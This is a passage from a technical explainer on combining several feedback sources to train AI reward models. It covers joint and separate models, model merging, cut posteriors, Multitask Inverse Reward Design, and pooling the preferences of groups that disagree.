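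One source can also help another by training the network they share. In gemma-2B, a small Google model, the head has about 2,000 weights and the rest of the network has about two billion parameters. Twenty thousand ratings may be enough to fit the head but not to train the whole network to detect factual errors. If comparisons from another source have already trained it to detect them, the ratings are needed only to estimate how much those errors matter.

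There are three main designs:

| Design | What learns the features | What learns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One score, trained on mixed data | All sources together | All sources together |
| Shared network with a head for each source or attribute | All sources together | Each source separately |
| Separate networks | Each source separately | Each source separately |

Even separate reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they share many features before they are trained on any feedback. Meta started both of its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the information the chat model had.

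Reward models can share features without sharing evidence about the reward. Suppose a network has learned to measure information and length perfectly, with one head for source A and another for source B. Each source's data still have the same gaps, so with the same priors as before, the heads would score the padded answer at 5 and 3, as the separate models did. A single head trained on both sources would give the correct score of −1.

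An intermediate design has one score, which the network multiplies by a different constant for each source. This is the joint model with a separate consistency parameter for each source, and it needs the same overlap between sources.

The advantage of shared features can be small. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) compared the second and third designs using small language models that write film reviews, rather than reward models. Three independent copies of GPT-2, used together, scored 0.664 for sentiment and 0.350 for informativeness, while a shared network with three heads scored 0.654 and 0.326. The shared network did slightly better on grammar, scoring 0.241 against 0.232.

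### Comparisons and ratings in one network

Reward models can use ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity as well as comparisons. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts a reply's rating on each attribute. A second, smaller network, trained on comparisons, then weights the attributes according to the prompt. This is similar to Meta's switch between helpfulness and safety, except that ArmoRM's weights are learned and can blend attributes instead of selecting just one.

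Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a shared network on both kinds of feedback at once. One head gives an overall score for comparisons, and the others predict attribute ratings. The loss is the sum of two parts:

Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on attribute ratings

The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts. After training, a developer can use the comparison head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or the average of the two.

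The two losses look unrelated, since one concerns the difference between two replies and the other the score of a single reply. Zhang and colleagues connect them through the slope of the logistic function, which is never more than ¼. If a model's difference in scores is wrong by some amount, its predicted probability can be wrong by at most a quarter of that amount. When the errors for the two replies are unrelated, this gives

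average error in predicted preferences ≤ ¼ × √(2 × mean squared error of the scores)

For example, if the scores have a typical (root mean squared) error of 0.4, the predicted preferences are wrong by at most 14 percentage points on average. So a model with accurate scores will also predict comparisons well. But a model can predict every preference correctly and still have a large squared error in its scores, because comparisons do not fix their zero point.

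They also argue that, with enough data, joint training makes both kinds of head more accurate than training either alone. Each source adds its own Fisher information about the shared parameters, just as the matrices H add up when we combine separate fits, and more information reduces random error. The argument assumes that one setting of the shared parameters is right for both sources. This assumption would fail if the network were too small to hold the features that both sources need.

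The results below are from RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two replies. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Base model and number of comparisons | Comparisons alone | Joint model, comparison head | Ratings alone | Joint model, attribute heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
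| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped in every case, and it helped the comparison head more when there were fewer comparisons. But the joint model was trained on both sources and each separate model on only one, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

In a smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues derived the comparisons from the ratings, so the comparisons added no new information. The attribute heads still improved from 50.0 to 56.3 on one dataset and from 51.3 to 56.8 on another, so the gain must have come from the way the network learned. However, the starting scores were close to chance, and a better method of training on ratings alone might have produced the same gain.

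The fairest test of joint training compared it with combining the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings. The joint and separate models all used gemma-2B, and the test prompts came from a different dataset than the training data. A larger reward model, trained on data similar to the test prompts, evaluated the results.

When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model against each reward, the combined separate models did better than two existing methods for making reward models robust. But when the task was to pick the best of up to 405 replies, the combined models did worse than the comparison model alone, which the researchers attribute to the weak ratings model. The joint model did best in both tests.

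The joint model's comparison head also did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. This suggests that training on the ratings had already improved the shared features, so averaging in the predicted ratings added little.

Zhang and colleagues also tested gemma-2B reward models on one familiar dataset and two unfamiliar ones. They trained these models on 400,000 comparisons, and the joint model on 20,000 ratings as well.

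| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three comparison models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Comparisons plus practice at writing text | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Joint model, comparison head | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The joint model beat a model trained on comparisons alone by nearly 10 points on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but by only about 2 on MT-Bench, where three combined comparison models did slightly better than the joint model. With 40,000 comparisons, the joint model's gains were about 7 points on HHH Alignment and 4 on MT-Bench. The tests did not include separate comparison and ratings models combined, so they are better evidence for adding ratings than for training jointly.

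Other developers have adopted similar losses. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, trains a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness on comparisons and absolute scores. The clearest pairs, such as one reply with top marks for both qualities and another with bottom marks, contribute to both parts of the loss.

### Mixing data or merging weights

Developers can also combine separately trained networks by averaging their parameters, which is known as model merging. If the networks are linear and use the same features, merging them gives the same result as averaging their scores. In the running example, the padded answer scores 4 either way.

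In deeper networks, averaging parameters and averaging outputs give different results. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. If one copy has u = v = 2 and another has u = v = −2, both multiply the input by 4, and so does the average of their outputs. But averaging their parameters gives u = v = 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. Merging works better when the networks start from the same pretrained model and training does not move their parameters far apart.

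Most research on merging concerns the language models that write replies, not the reward models that score them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with mixing training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their ten datasets fell into five groups, covering the three goals alone or in pairs. For merging, they trained one model on each group and combined the five using a dozen existing methods and their own new method, RESM. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups, using three different ways to choose the proportions or filter the examples.

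They measured helpfulness with eight tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and honesty with a test for made-up facts. The harmlessness score combines a safety test with a test for refusals of harmless requests. Higher numbers are better throughout, and the last column averages the relative gains on the three goals.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals | Average gain |
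|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average of weights | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Plain average of weights | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
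| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

Plain weight averaging did worse than the best data mixture on both base models, while RESM did better on both. RESM breaks each model's changes into separate directions, gives less weight to changes that look like noise, and reduces overlap between models before adding the changes. TSVM, an older method that RESM builds on, also did better than the best mixture, with average gains of 13.0% on Llama and 2.5% on Mistral.

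The individual tests were less one-sided. Mixing beat RESM on helpfulness with Llama and on honesty with Mistral. More than three quarters of RESM's average gain on Llama came from harmlessness, and all of that came from fewer needless refusals. On the safety test, the merged Llama model did slightly worse than before training, while the best mixture did slightly better. On Mistral, RESM beat the mixture on both parts of harmlessness. The individual scores for the best Llama mixture imply an average gain of about 9%, a little below the published 10.2%, but the ranking stays the same.

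### When merging imitates joint training

Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, used merging to choose training data without training a model on every candidate mixture. They trained a separate model on each dataset, averaged the weights for every combination, and then trained a model on the data mixture whose average did best on the target task. In tests on image classification and on Japanese and English language tasks, the performance of the merged models correlated strongly with that of models trained on the mixed data. *MergeMix* (2026) reports a similar match between merging weights and data proportions for mathematics and code.

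This shows that merging can rank mixtures correctly, but a merged model may still be worse than one trained on the mixture. Tao and colleagues note that proving the two equivalent requires restrictive conditions, such as a convex loss, which has no separate minima for different models to converge to.

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where merging failed badly. The researchers trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code. As they gave the code model more weight in the average, the merged model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%. In another experiment, they merged a model that gave short answers with one that reasoned at length. The merged model tended to use one style for everything, regardless of which style was requested.

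They fixed both problems by training each model on 70% of its own data and 30% of the other's. The mathematics and code models then stayed accurate over a wide range of merging weights, and the merged model could again switch between short and long answers. Meta's reward models also shared some training data, and the robust committee machine gave every Gaussian process a common subset of the data. In each case, the shared data made separately trained models more accurate or easier to combine.

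### Recent practice

Developers still use both approaches. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open NVIDIA model whose developers addressed the conflict between helpfulness and safety through their choice of comparisons for training the reward model. These comparisons favour safe replies over unsafe ones for harmful prompts, and acceptable answers over needless refusals for safe prompts. The reward model can therefore learn directly from them to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, whereas Anthropic's two original sources provided that distinction only when combined.

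*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also trains a single reward model, but weights training examples differently because their sources vary in quality. Separate reward models are still used. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter chatbot using one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm.

Using a single judge for harmful and harmless requests does not remove the conflict between refusing the former and answering the latter in the chatbot it trains. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that takes account of whether a request is harmful. Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for a specialised safety model. During this training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage raised answers to harmless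 requests by 9.9% and lowered refusals of harmful ones by 4.4%.

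## When a joint model does worse than separate ones

Several small reward models lost accuracy when Tanwar and Atanasova trained them on two sources instead of one. In Baur and colleagues' tests, one badly modelled demonstration more than halved a joint model's score in a grid world. Under a basic theorem of decision theory, extra evidence never lowers the expected quality of a decision if the model is correct and inference is exact. Reward learning often meets neither condition, so these results need not contradict the theorem.

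### Why extra evidence should not hurt

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users prefer short replies and the rest prefer long ones. A chatbot that always replies briefly suits 90% of users. Suppose the developer has a signal about each user's preference that is right 80% of the time. When the signal points to a long reply, the probability that the user prefers a short one is still 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%, so the chatbot should keep replying briefly. If the signal were right 95% of the time, that probability would be only 32%. The chatbot should then follow the signal, which would suit 95% of users.

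The general proof is short. Before seeing the evidence, the developer could commit to ignoring it and making whatever decision is best on current information. After any observation, the decision that is best under the posterior has at least as high an expected reward as that fixed decision. Averaging over the possible observations gives

average of (best expected reward after each observation) ≥ best expected reward with no observation

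This holds on average, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. It also assumes that the evidence takes no resources to gather and that everyone involved wants the same thing, which may not be true when feedback comes from different groups.

The developer must also know how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the developer believes that the signal is right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. When the signal points to a long reply, the calculated probability that the user prefers a short one is now 8%, so the chatbot follows the signal every time. Its replies then suit only 80% of users, whereas always giving short replies would have suited 90%.

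Exact inference weighs every possible reward function by its posterior probability, but most developers fit one set of parameters and act as if it were right. With little data, this alone can make a joint model worse than an average of separate ones.

### Small samples

Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, showed that an average of forecasts from small models can beat one large model even when the large model is correct. They studied an outcome that depends on two predictors:

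outcome = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise

The joint forecast comes from one regression on both predictors. The alternative is to run a separate regression on each predictor and average the two forecasts.

Take two uncorrelated predictors with variance 1, effects of 0.2 each, noise with variance 1, and T observations. The noise alone gives every forecast a mean squared error of 1. Estimating each effect adds about 1/T, so the joint forecast has an added error of 2/T. Each separate regression also has an estimation error of about 1/T, but averaging halves the forecasts, which divides their squared estimation errors by four. The total is 0.5/T. Unfortunately, averaging also halves the effects themselves. Each predictor gets a weight of about 0.1 instead of 0.2, which adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the error however much data there is. The average is therefore better when

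2/T > 0.5/T + 0.02

which means below about 75 observations.

Under Huang and Lee's general condition, the average does better than the joint model when data are scarce, the noise is large or the predictors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the average would do better up to roughly 800 observations in the same example. At that correlation, each separate regression picks up most of the other predictor's effect, so the average gives each predictor a weight of 0.18, close to the correct 0.2.

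Their simulations suggest that averaging separate models can reduce error slightly but can also increase it a lot. With 100 observations, uncorrelated predictors and effects of 0.5, the average's squared error was 0.8% lower than the joint model's when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, but almost three times the joint model's when the standard deviation was 0.25. The gains from averaging were larger with only 20 observations, at 8% to 9%.

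Huang and Lee also argue that averaging can do better than a joint model in large samples if both leave out a relevant variable. For ordinary linear regression, this can't be true in the limit. The average is a weighted sum of the same predictors, and with enough data the joint regression finds the weighted sum with the lowest squared error. In the simulated case they present as evidence, the average's advantage at 1,000 observations was under 0.2%, about what estimation error would produce.

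### Shrinkage in a joint model

Much of the average's advantage comes from shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero. When the predictors are uncorrelated, each separate regression gives its predictor nearly the same weight as the joint regression does. Averaging the forecasts of two such regressions is then almost the same as halving the joint forecast. A developer can instead shrink a joint model directly.

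If we multiply the joint forecast by c, the added error in the example is (1 − c)² × 0.08 + c² × 2/T. The table compares the forecast using the best c with the other two forecasts.

| Observations | Joint regression | Equal average | Joint regression with the best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 75 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

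With 25 observations, the ordinary joint regression is no better than always forecasting zero, as both have an added error of 0.08. The best c is ½ here, so the average and the shrunk joint forecast tie. At other sample sizes the average shrinks by the wrong amount, because it always uses ½, while the best c approaches 1 as data accumulate.

A Bayesian joint model with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 0.04 on each effect shrinks by the best amount here, so the theorem about free evidence still holds. The ordinary regression did badly because it used no prior. In practice, a developer wouldn't know the right variance in advance and would have to choose it by testing several values on held-out data, which would give slightly worse results than those in the last column.

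Huang and Lee also used real data from 1927 to 2003 on the US equity premium, the return on shares minus the risk-free interest rate. They had 12 predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They tried an ordinary joint regression and a regularised one that first compresses the predictors into a few summaries (principal components). The table gives each method's squared error divided by the squared error from always forecasting the past average.

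| Method | Monthly, from 1969 | Monthly, from 1980 | Annual, from 1969 | Annual, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 12 forecasts | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.983 |
| Average with fitted weights | 1.059 | 1.061 | 5.182 | 6.465 |
| Regression on all 12 predictors | 1.010 | 1.059 | 1.901 | 1.998 |
| Regression on one summary | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.034 | 1.250 |

Only the equal average beat the past average in all four columns. The annual forecasts from 1969 used 42 years of data to fit each model. That gave the full regression about three observations per parameter, and its error was nearly twice that of the past average.

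Averaging with fitted weights did even worse on annual data. Huang and Lee got much better results by moving the fitted weights most of the way back towards equal weights. Developers who weight their reward models using a small set of new comparisons could run into the same problem.

These results don't settle whether a well-regularised joint model would have done better, because Huang and Lee didn't include a joint regression with a penalty on large weights, which would have been a fairer comparison. An equal average of 12 forecasts shrinks each predictor's effect heavily, which suits a quantity as hard to predict as share returns. The single summary didn't have this advantage, and its principal components capture how the predictors vary together, regardless of which ones predict returns.

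### One source with a wrong likelihood

Regularisation doesn't help much when a source's likelihood is wrong. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) calls a model misspecified when the analyst is not willing to act as if it were correct. A slightly slow clock is not misspecified in this sense if the error doesn't matter for its purpose.

Suppose trained raters give 100 ratings of a chatbot's new writing style, and crowdworkers give another 1,000. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The trained raters are right on average, but the crowdworkers' ratings are 0.5 too high, perhaps because their rating page starts with a high rating already selected. A joint model that treats both groups as unbiased takes the mean of all 1,100 ratings. Its estimate is about 0.45 too high, with a standard error of only 0.03. More crowdworker ratings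 would bring the bias closer to 0.5 while making the standard error even smaller.

The trained raters' ratings alone would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1. Averaging the two groups' means equally would reduce the bias, but the estimate would still be 0.25 too high.

A better joint model would include an unknown bias for the crowdworkers. If the prior on that bias were vague, the trained raters' marks would determine the estimate and the crowdworkers' marks would mainly reveal the bias. This works when the developer has guessed what kind of fault to expect. The developer could instead reduce the data to a summary that the model can describe correctly, an option Nott and colleagues review. For example, a developer who distrusts how people use a rating scale could keep only which of two replies each person rated higher.

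### Cutting feedback

Statisticians have a more general remedy called cutting feedback. Let θ₁ be the parameters that both sources inform and θ₂ the parameters that only the suspect source informs. Write D₁ for the trusted data and D₂ for the suspect data. The ordinary joint posterior, which statisticians call the full posterior, is

p(θ₁ | D₁, D₂) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, D₂)

and the cut posterior is

p(θ₁ | D₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, D₂)

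The only change is that D₂ no longer affects θ₁. The trusted source's conclusions, including their uncertainty, still feed into the estimate of θ₂.

Cutting therefore keeps information that score averaging loses. Suppose source A is suspect in the padded-answer example. Source B alone gives a weight of 3 for information. Source A gives a sum of 2 for the weights for information and length, so the weight for length is 2 − 3 = −1. The cut posterior recovers the true weights, although A had no influence on the weight for information. An error in A's likelihood would still distort the weight for length, because only A provides evidence about it.

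*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) describes an application to cervical cancer in 13 countries. Surveys measure how common a high-risk virus is in each country, and a second model uses those rates to predict cancer cases. The second model is wrong, and in the full posterior the cancer data change the estimated infection rates to improve its fit, even though the surveys measured infection directly. This distorts the estimated relationship between infection and cancer. The cut posterior takes the infection rates from the surveys alone and gives a very different relationship.

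Cutting is common in other fields too. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) mentions studies that estimate each patient's probability of receiving a treatment before estimating the treatment's effect. Doctors choose treatments before anyone knows the outcome, so it seems natural not to let the outcomes change the first estimate.

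### When cutting is worth the cost

Frazier and Nott compare the two posteriors in large samples, assuming that the trusted source's model is correct. If the suspect source's model is badly wrong, the cut posterior for the shared parameters concentrates on their true values and the full posterior concentrates elsewhere. If the suspect source's model is only mildly wrong, the full posterior is biased but has less variance because it uses more data. For point estimates, cutting reduces the mean squared error when the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds.

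The two groups of raters show how fine this balance can be. Using only the trained raters is better if the square of the crowdworkers' bias is greater than

1/100 + 1/1,000 = 0.011

which means a bias above about 0.105. That is also the standard error of the difference between the two groups' means. When the choice is close, then, the bias is about as large as the difference that chance alone would produce between two unbiased groups, and the data can't reliably show whether to cut.

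A semi-modular posterior is a compromise for these uncertain cases. For the shared parameters, it mixes the two posteriors:

(1 − ω) × cut posterior + ω × full posterior

Frazier and Nott choose ω by dividing the variance that cutting adds by the squared difference between the two estimates, with a maximum of 1. For the raters, this added variance is 0.0091. If the cut and full estimates differ by 0.45, ω is 0.04, so the result is almost entirely the cut posterior. If they differ by 0.1, ω is 0.91.

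Frazier and Nott prove that when the fault is mild, this kind of mixture is at least as accurate as the cut posterior in large samples, under certain conditions. Cutting must add variance across several parameters, and the total added must be at least twice the amount in the worst-affected direction. Under one convenient measure of error, this requires at least three parameters, so the guarantee doesn't cover the raters' single unknown, although the mixture can still help there. The mixture also beats the full posterior when cutting removes at least as much squared bias as it adds variance. When the fault is severe, ω shrinks to zero and the mixture becomes the cut posterior.

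In one simulation, they estimated how noisy the measurements were in one of 100 groups. That group's true mean was far from the others'. The joint model gave almost no probability to such a large distance, so it wrongly attributed some of it to noise. They moved the group's mean closer to the rest as they added observations. The table shows the squared error, multiplied by 100.

| Observations per group | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Semi-modular posterior |
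|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.69 | 3.58 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The best weight depends on the quantity of interest. When Frazier and Nott applied the rule to a model of early Mesopotamian farming, it gave the full posterior no weight for the main parameter and between 0.2 and 1 for five others.

The cut posterior's intervals are reliable in general only for the shared parameters, and Pompe and colleagues show that its other intervals can be too narrow. In a simulation where the errors in the two sources were correlated and the second model was wrong, 95% intervals for the sum of two parameters contained the correct value only 84% of the time. With their alternative method, which gives the observations random weights, refits the two models in order, and repeats this many times, the intervals contained it 94% of the time.

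Cutting also depends on knowing which source to trust. It would have protected Baur and colleagues' joint model only if someone had suspected beforehand that the demonstration was faulty. If the trusted source is the faulty one, cutting discards the evidence that could have corrected it.

### Alice, toast and cake

Sometimes there is no good reason to trust one source over the other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words would confidently infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices would confidently infer that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong, but it is unclear which. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and give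 in to temptation.

A joint model multiplies the two likelihoods. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that when the sources conflict, every possible reward has a low likelihood under one or the other, so rescaling the product to total 1 is likely to produce garbage. The result can also look very certain. Suppose Alice's words are 99 times as likely if she prefers toast, and her choices are 9,999 times as likely if she prefers cake. Starting from even odds, the joint model gives cake a probability of 99%. If she actually prefers toast, the model is confident and wrong because the faulty likelihood was more extreme.

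With normal distributions, a joint model may give an answer that neither source supports. Let r be the reward of toast minus the reward of cake. Suppose Alice's words give r a mean of 2, her choices give it a mean of −2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a flat prior, multiplying the two distributions gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. A robot that used this result would be confident that Alice hardly cares which she gets. The standard deviation would be the same if both sources had given a mean of 2, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the means are.

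A joint model can avoid this if it allows for broken sources. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose each source has a 10% chance of carrying no information. Alice's words then favour toast by about 16 to 1, and her choices favour cake by about 19 to 1. Together they give cake a probability of 54%, which is a much more sensible summary of the conflict. The developer still has to choose the 10%, and the model treats a broken source as random, though it may mislead consistently.

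### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues take a different approach. They start from two finished reward functions and look for a distribution over possible rewards that an agent can use while it learns more. The agent should be able to act, ask useful questions, and avoid destroying options that it might need later. They set out four requirements for the distribution:

- **Mixed features.** If each input might be wrong about some features, the distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other.
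- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose four flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. One input favours the cheapest and the other the fastest. The distribution should include rewards that favour each of the four, so that a booking assistant knows to ask.
- **Agreement.** When both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- **Balance.** The behaviour that each input favours should be about equally probable, even if one input's numbers are much larger.

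Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines behaviour instead of scores. It picks a random proportion, such as 30%, and simulates a set of episodes, with 30% from an agent that pursues the first reward and the rest from an agent that pursues the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward that would produce the same mixture on average. Repeating these steps with new proportions gives the distribution over rewards.

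Because MIRD works with behaviour, multiplying one input reward by ten doesn't give it ten times the influence. If the environment and planning method stay the same, an agent that follows any reward in MIRD's distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would have done with the worse of the two inputs. Averaging scores doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example of the robot and the trap showed.

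MIRD meets the requirements for agreement and balance, but not the one for mixed features, and it misses some trade-offs when the inputs conflict on more than one feature. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from all the rewards that mix features of the two inputs, instead of from the inputs alone. It meets three requirements in full, but only the weakest version of the agreement requirement. The number of mixed rewards also doubles with every feature the inputs differ on, so 30 such features would give more than a billion.

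### Testing MIRD in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. It also receives a penalty for actions that would make rewards in the distribution harder to satisfy.

In one test, the first input gave 3 points for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. If each input might be wrong about the food it scores highest, Alice may want pasta, so the agent should keep the flour. MIRD made dough, while MIRD-IF kept the flour, as did three simpler methods, including uniform points, which takes each feature's weight from either input at random.

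The researchers then used the same set-up to test agreement. Neither input would lead an agent to make pasta, so by this standard the agent should make dough. MIRD and the simple sum of the two rewards passed, while the methods that had kept the flour failed. The two tests make incompatible assumptions about what Alice wants. Together they show that a method that gives more weight to agreement between the inputs does worse when both inputs share a mistake.

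When both inputs supported making cake, the agent made it under every method except the one that used a normal distribution centred on the average. That distribution had a fixed spread, which left about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent did not make it.

In the last test, one input gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The agent should have made dough and waited. Simply adding the two inputs always led the agent to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the input with the larger number, although they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

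The uniform points method meets the requirements for mixed features and balance, and the weakest version of the agreement requirement, without simulating any behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that it works well if the only aim is to preserve options. MIRD's advantages should matter more when the agent has to act on the distribution. They didn't test how well any method helps an agent choose its questions. They also specified most of the rewards by hand, so it isn't clear how MIRD would perform with large neural reward models.

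### Practical reasons for keeping models separate

Separate models can be useful even when a joint model would be more accurate, for example when sources can't share their data. A hospital might let a developer use a reward model trained on patients' feedback without sharing the conversations themselves. This exposes much less than handing over the data, though the model can still reveal something about the records it was trained on.

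Cost is another reason to train models separately. Huang and Lee cite earlier economists who noted that pooling all the information is often impossible or too expensive, especially for real-time forecasts. With separate models, a developer who gets new ratings every week can retrain only the ratings model. But scoring a reply then requires running every model, and a developer who scores millions of replies during reinforcement learning may spend more on those extra runs than on training.

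Separate models are also easier to inspect and replace. If a company discovers that one vendor's raters were clicking at random, it can drop that vendor's model from the average the same day. With a joint neural network, the company usually has to retrain the model without that vendor's data.

Finally, separate models make disagreements visible. A developer with one model of Alice's words and another of her choices would see that they rank toast and cake in opposite orders, and could ask her about it. A joint network gives each food a single score, so the conflict might show up only as a poor fit to the training data. A developer who uses a joint model can still fit separate ones as a check, but this can miss errors that the models share, as with the padded answer.

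## When the sources reflect different people's preferences

Alice's words and choices conflicted, but both were evidence about what one person wants. Doctors and patients who disagree about a chatbot's replies may want different things, and then no amount of evidence will reveal a single reward that is right for everyone. People use "combining feedback" to mean both estimating a set of preferences from several sources and settling on one reward for people who disagree, which also requires a rule for how much each person counts. Pooling evidence is a way to estimate preferences. A developer who pools everyone's data and fits a single reward to it still applies such a rule, usually without having chosen it.

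### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a developer has many comparisons of two replies, X and Y. One group supplies 70% of them, and its members favour X by 1 unit of reward. A second group supplies the other 30%, and its members favour Y by 5 units. If everyone has β = 1, people in the first group choose X 73.1% of the time and people in the second choose it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, X wins

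0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4%

of the comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model without group labels fits this figure by scoring X higher by 0.06, so a chatbot trained on it would give reply X.

Separate models recover a lead for X of +1 in one group and −5 in the other. Their weighted average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, which favours Y. Pooling the data without group labels loses the strength of each group's preference, which separate fitting preserves. The loss comes from dropping the labels, because a joint model that is given them and can fit a different reward to each group also recovers +1 and −5.

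The pooled model underweights the second group because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. That group already picks Y nearly every time, so if its members favoured Y by 50 units instead of 5, X's share of the wins would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%.

The figure of −0.8 also depends on the groups being equally consistent, so that their units of reward are comparable. If the second group favoured Y by only 1 unit and had a consistency of 5, its answers would be the same but the average would be +0.4, in favour of X. Overlapping comparisons can't distinguish these cases when each group has its own reward.

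The weights are a separate decision. If the two groups were equally common among the chatbot's users, and the first had only supplied more data, the average would be −2. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a weighted sum of the groups' rewards is essentially the only rule that gives a well-defined ranking. A rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails because it depends on the unknown constant in each group's rewards. They favour counting everyone equally but regard the weights as a social question, because a policymaker, for example, might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

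### Pooled comparisons as a vote

With only two replies, the pooled model favours the one that wins more comparisons, as in an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more replies, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, also a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to another reply, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often and the model can give any reply any score.

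The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the correct total number of wins for each reply. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the replies that actually win more must get higher scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained with the pooled model therefore leaves the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

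Borda counts can also pick a surprising winner when everyone's preferences are equally strong. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures, since A wins every head-to-head contest. The majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

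The ranking also depends on which replies the developer happens to include. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| Reply | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

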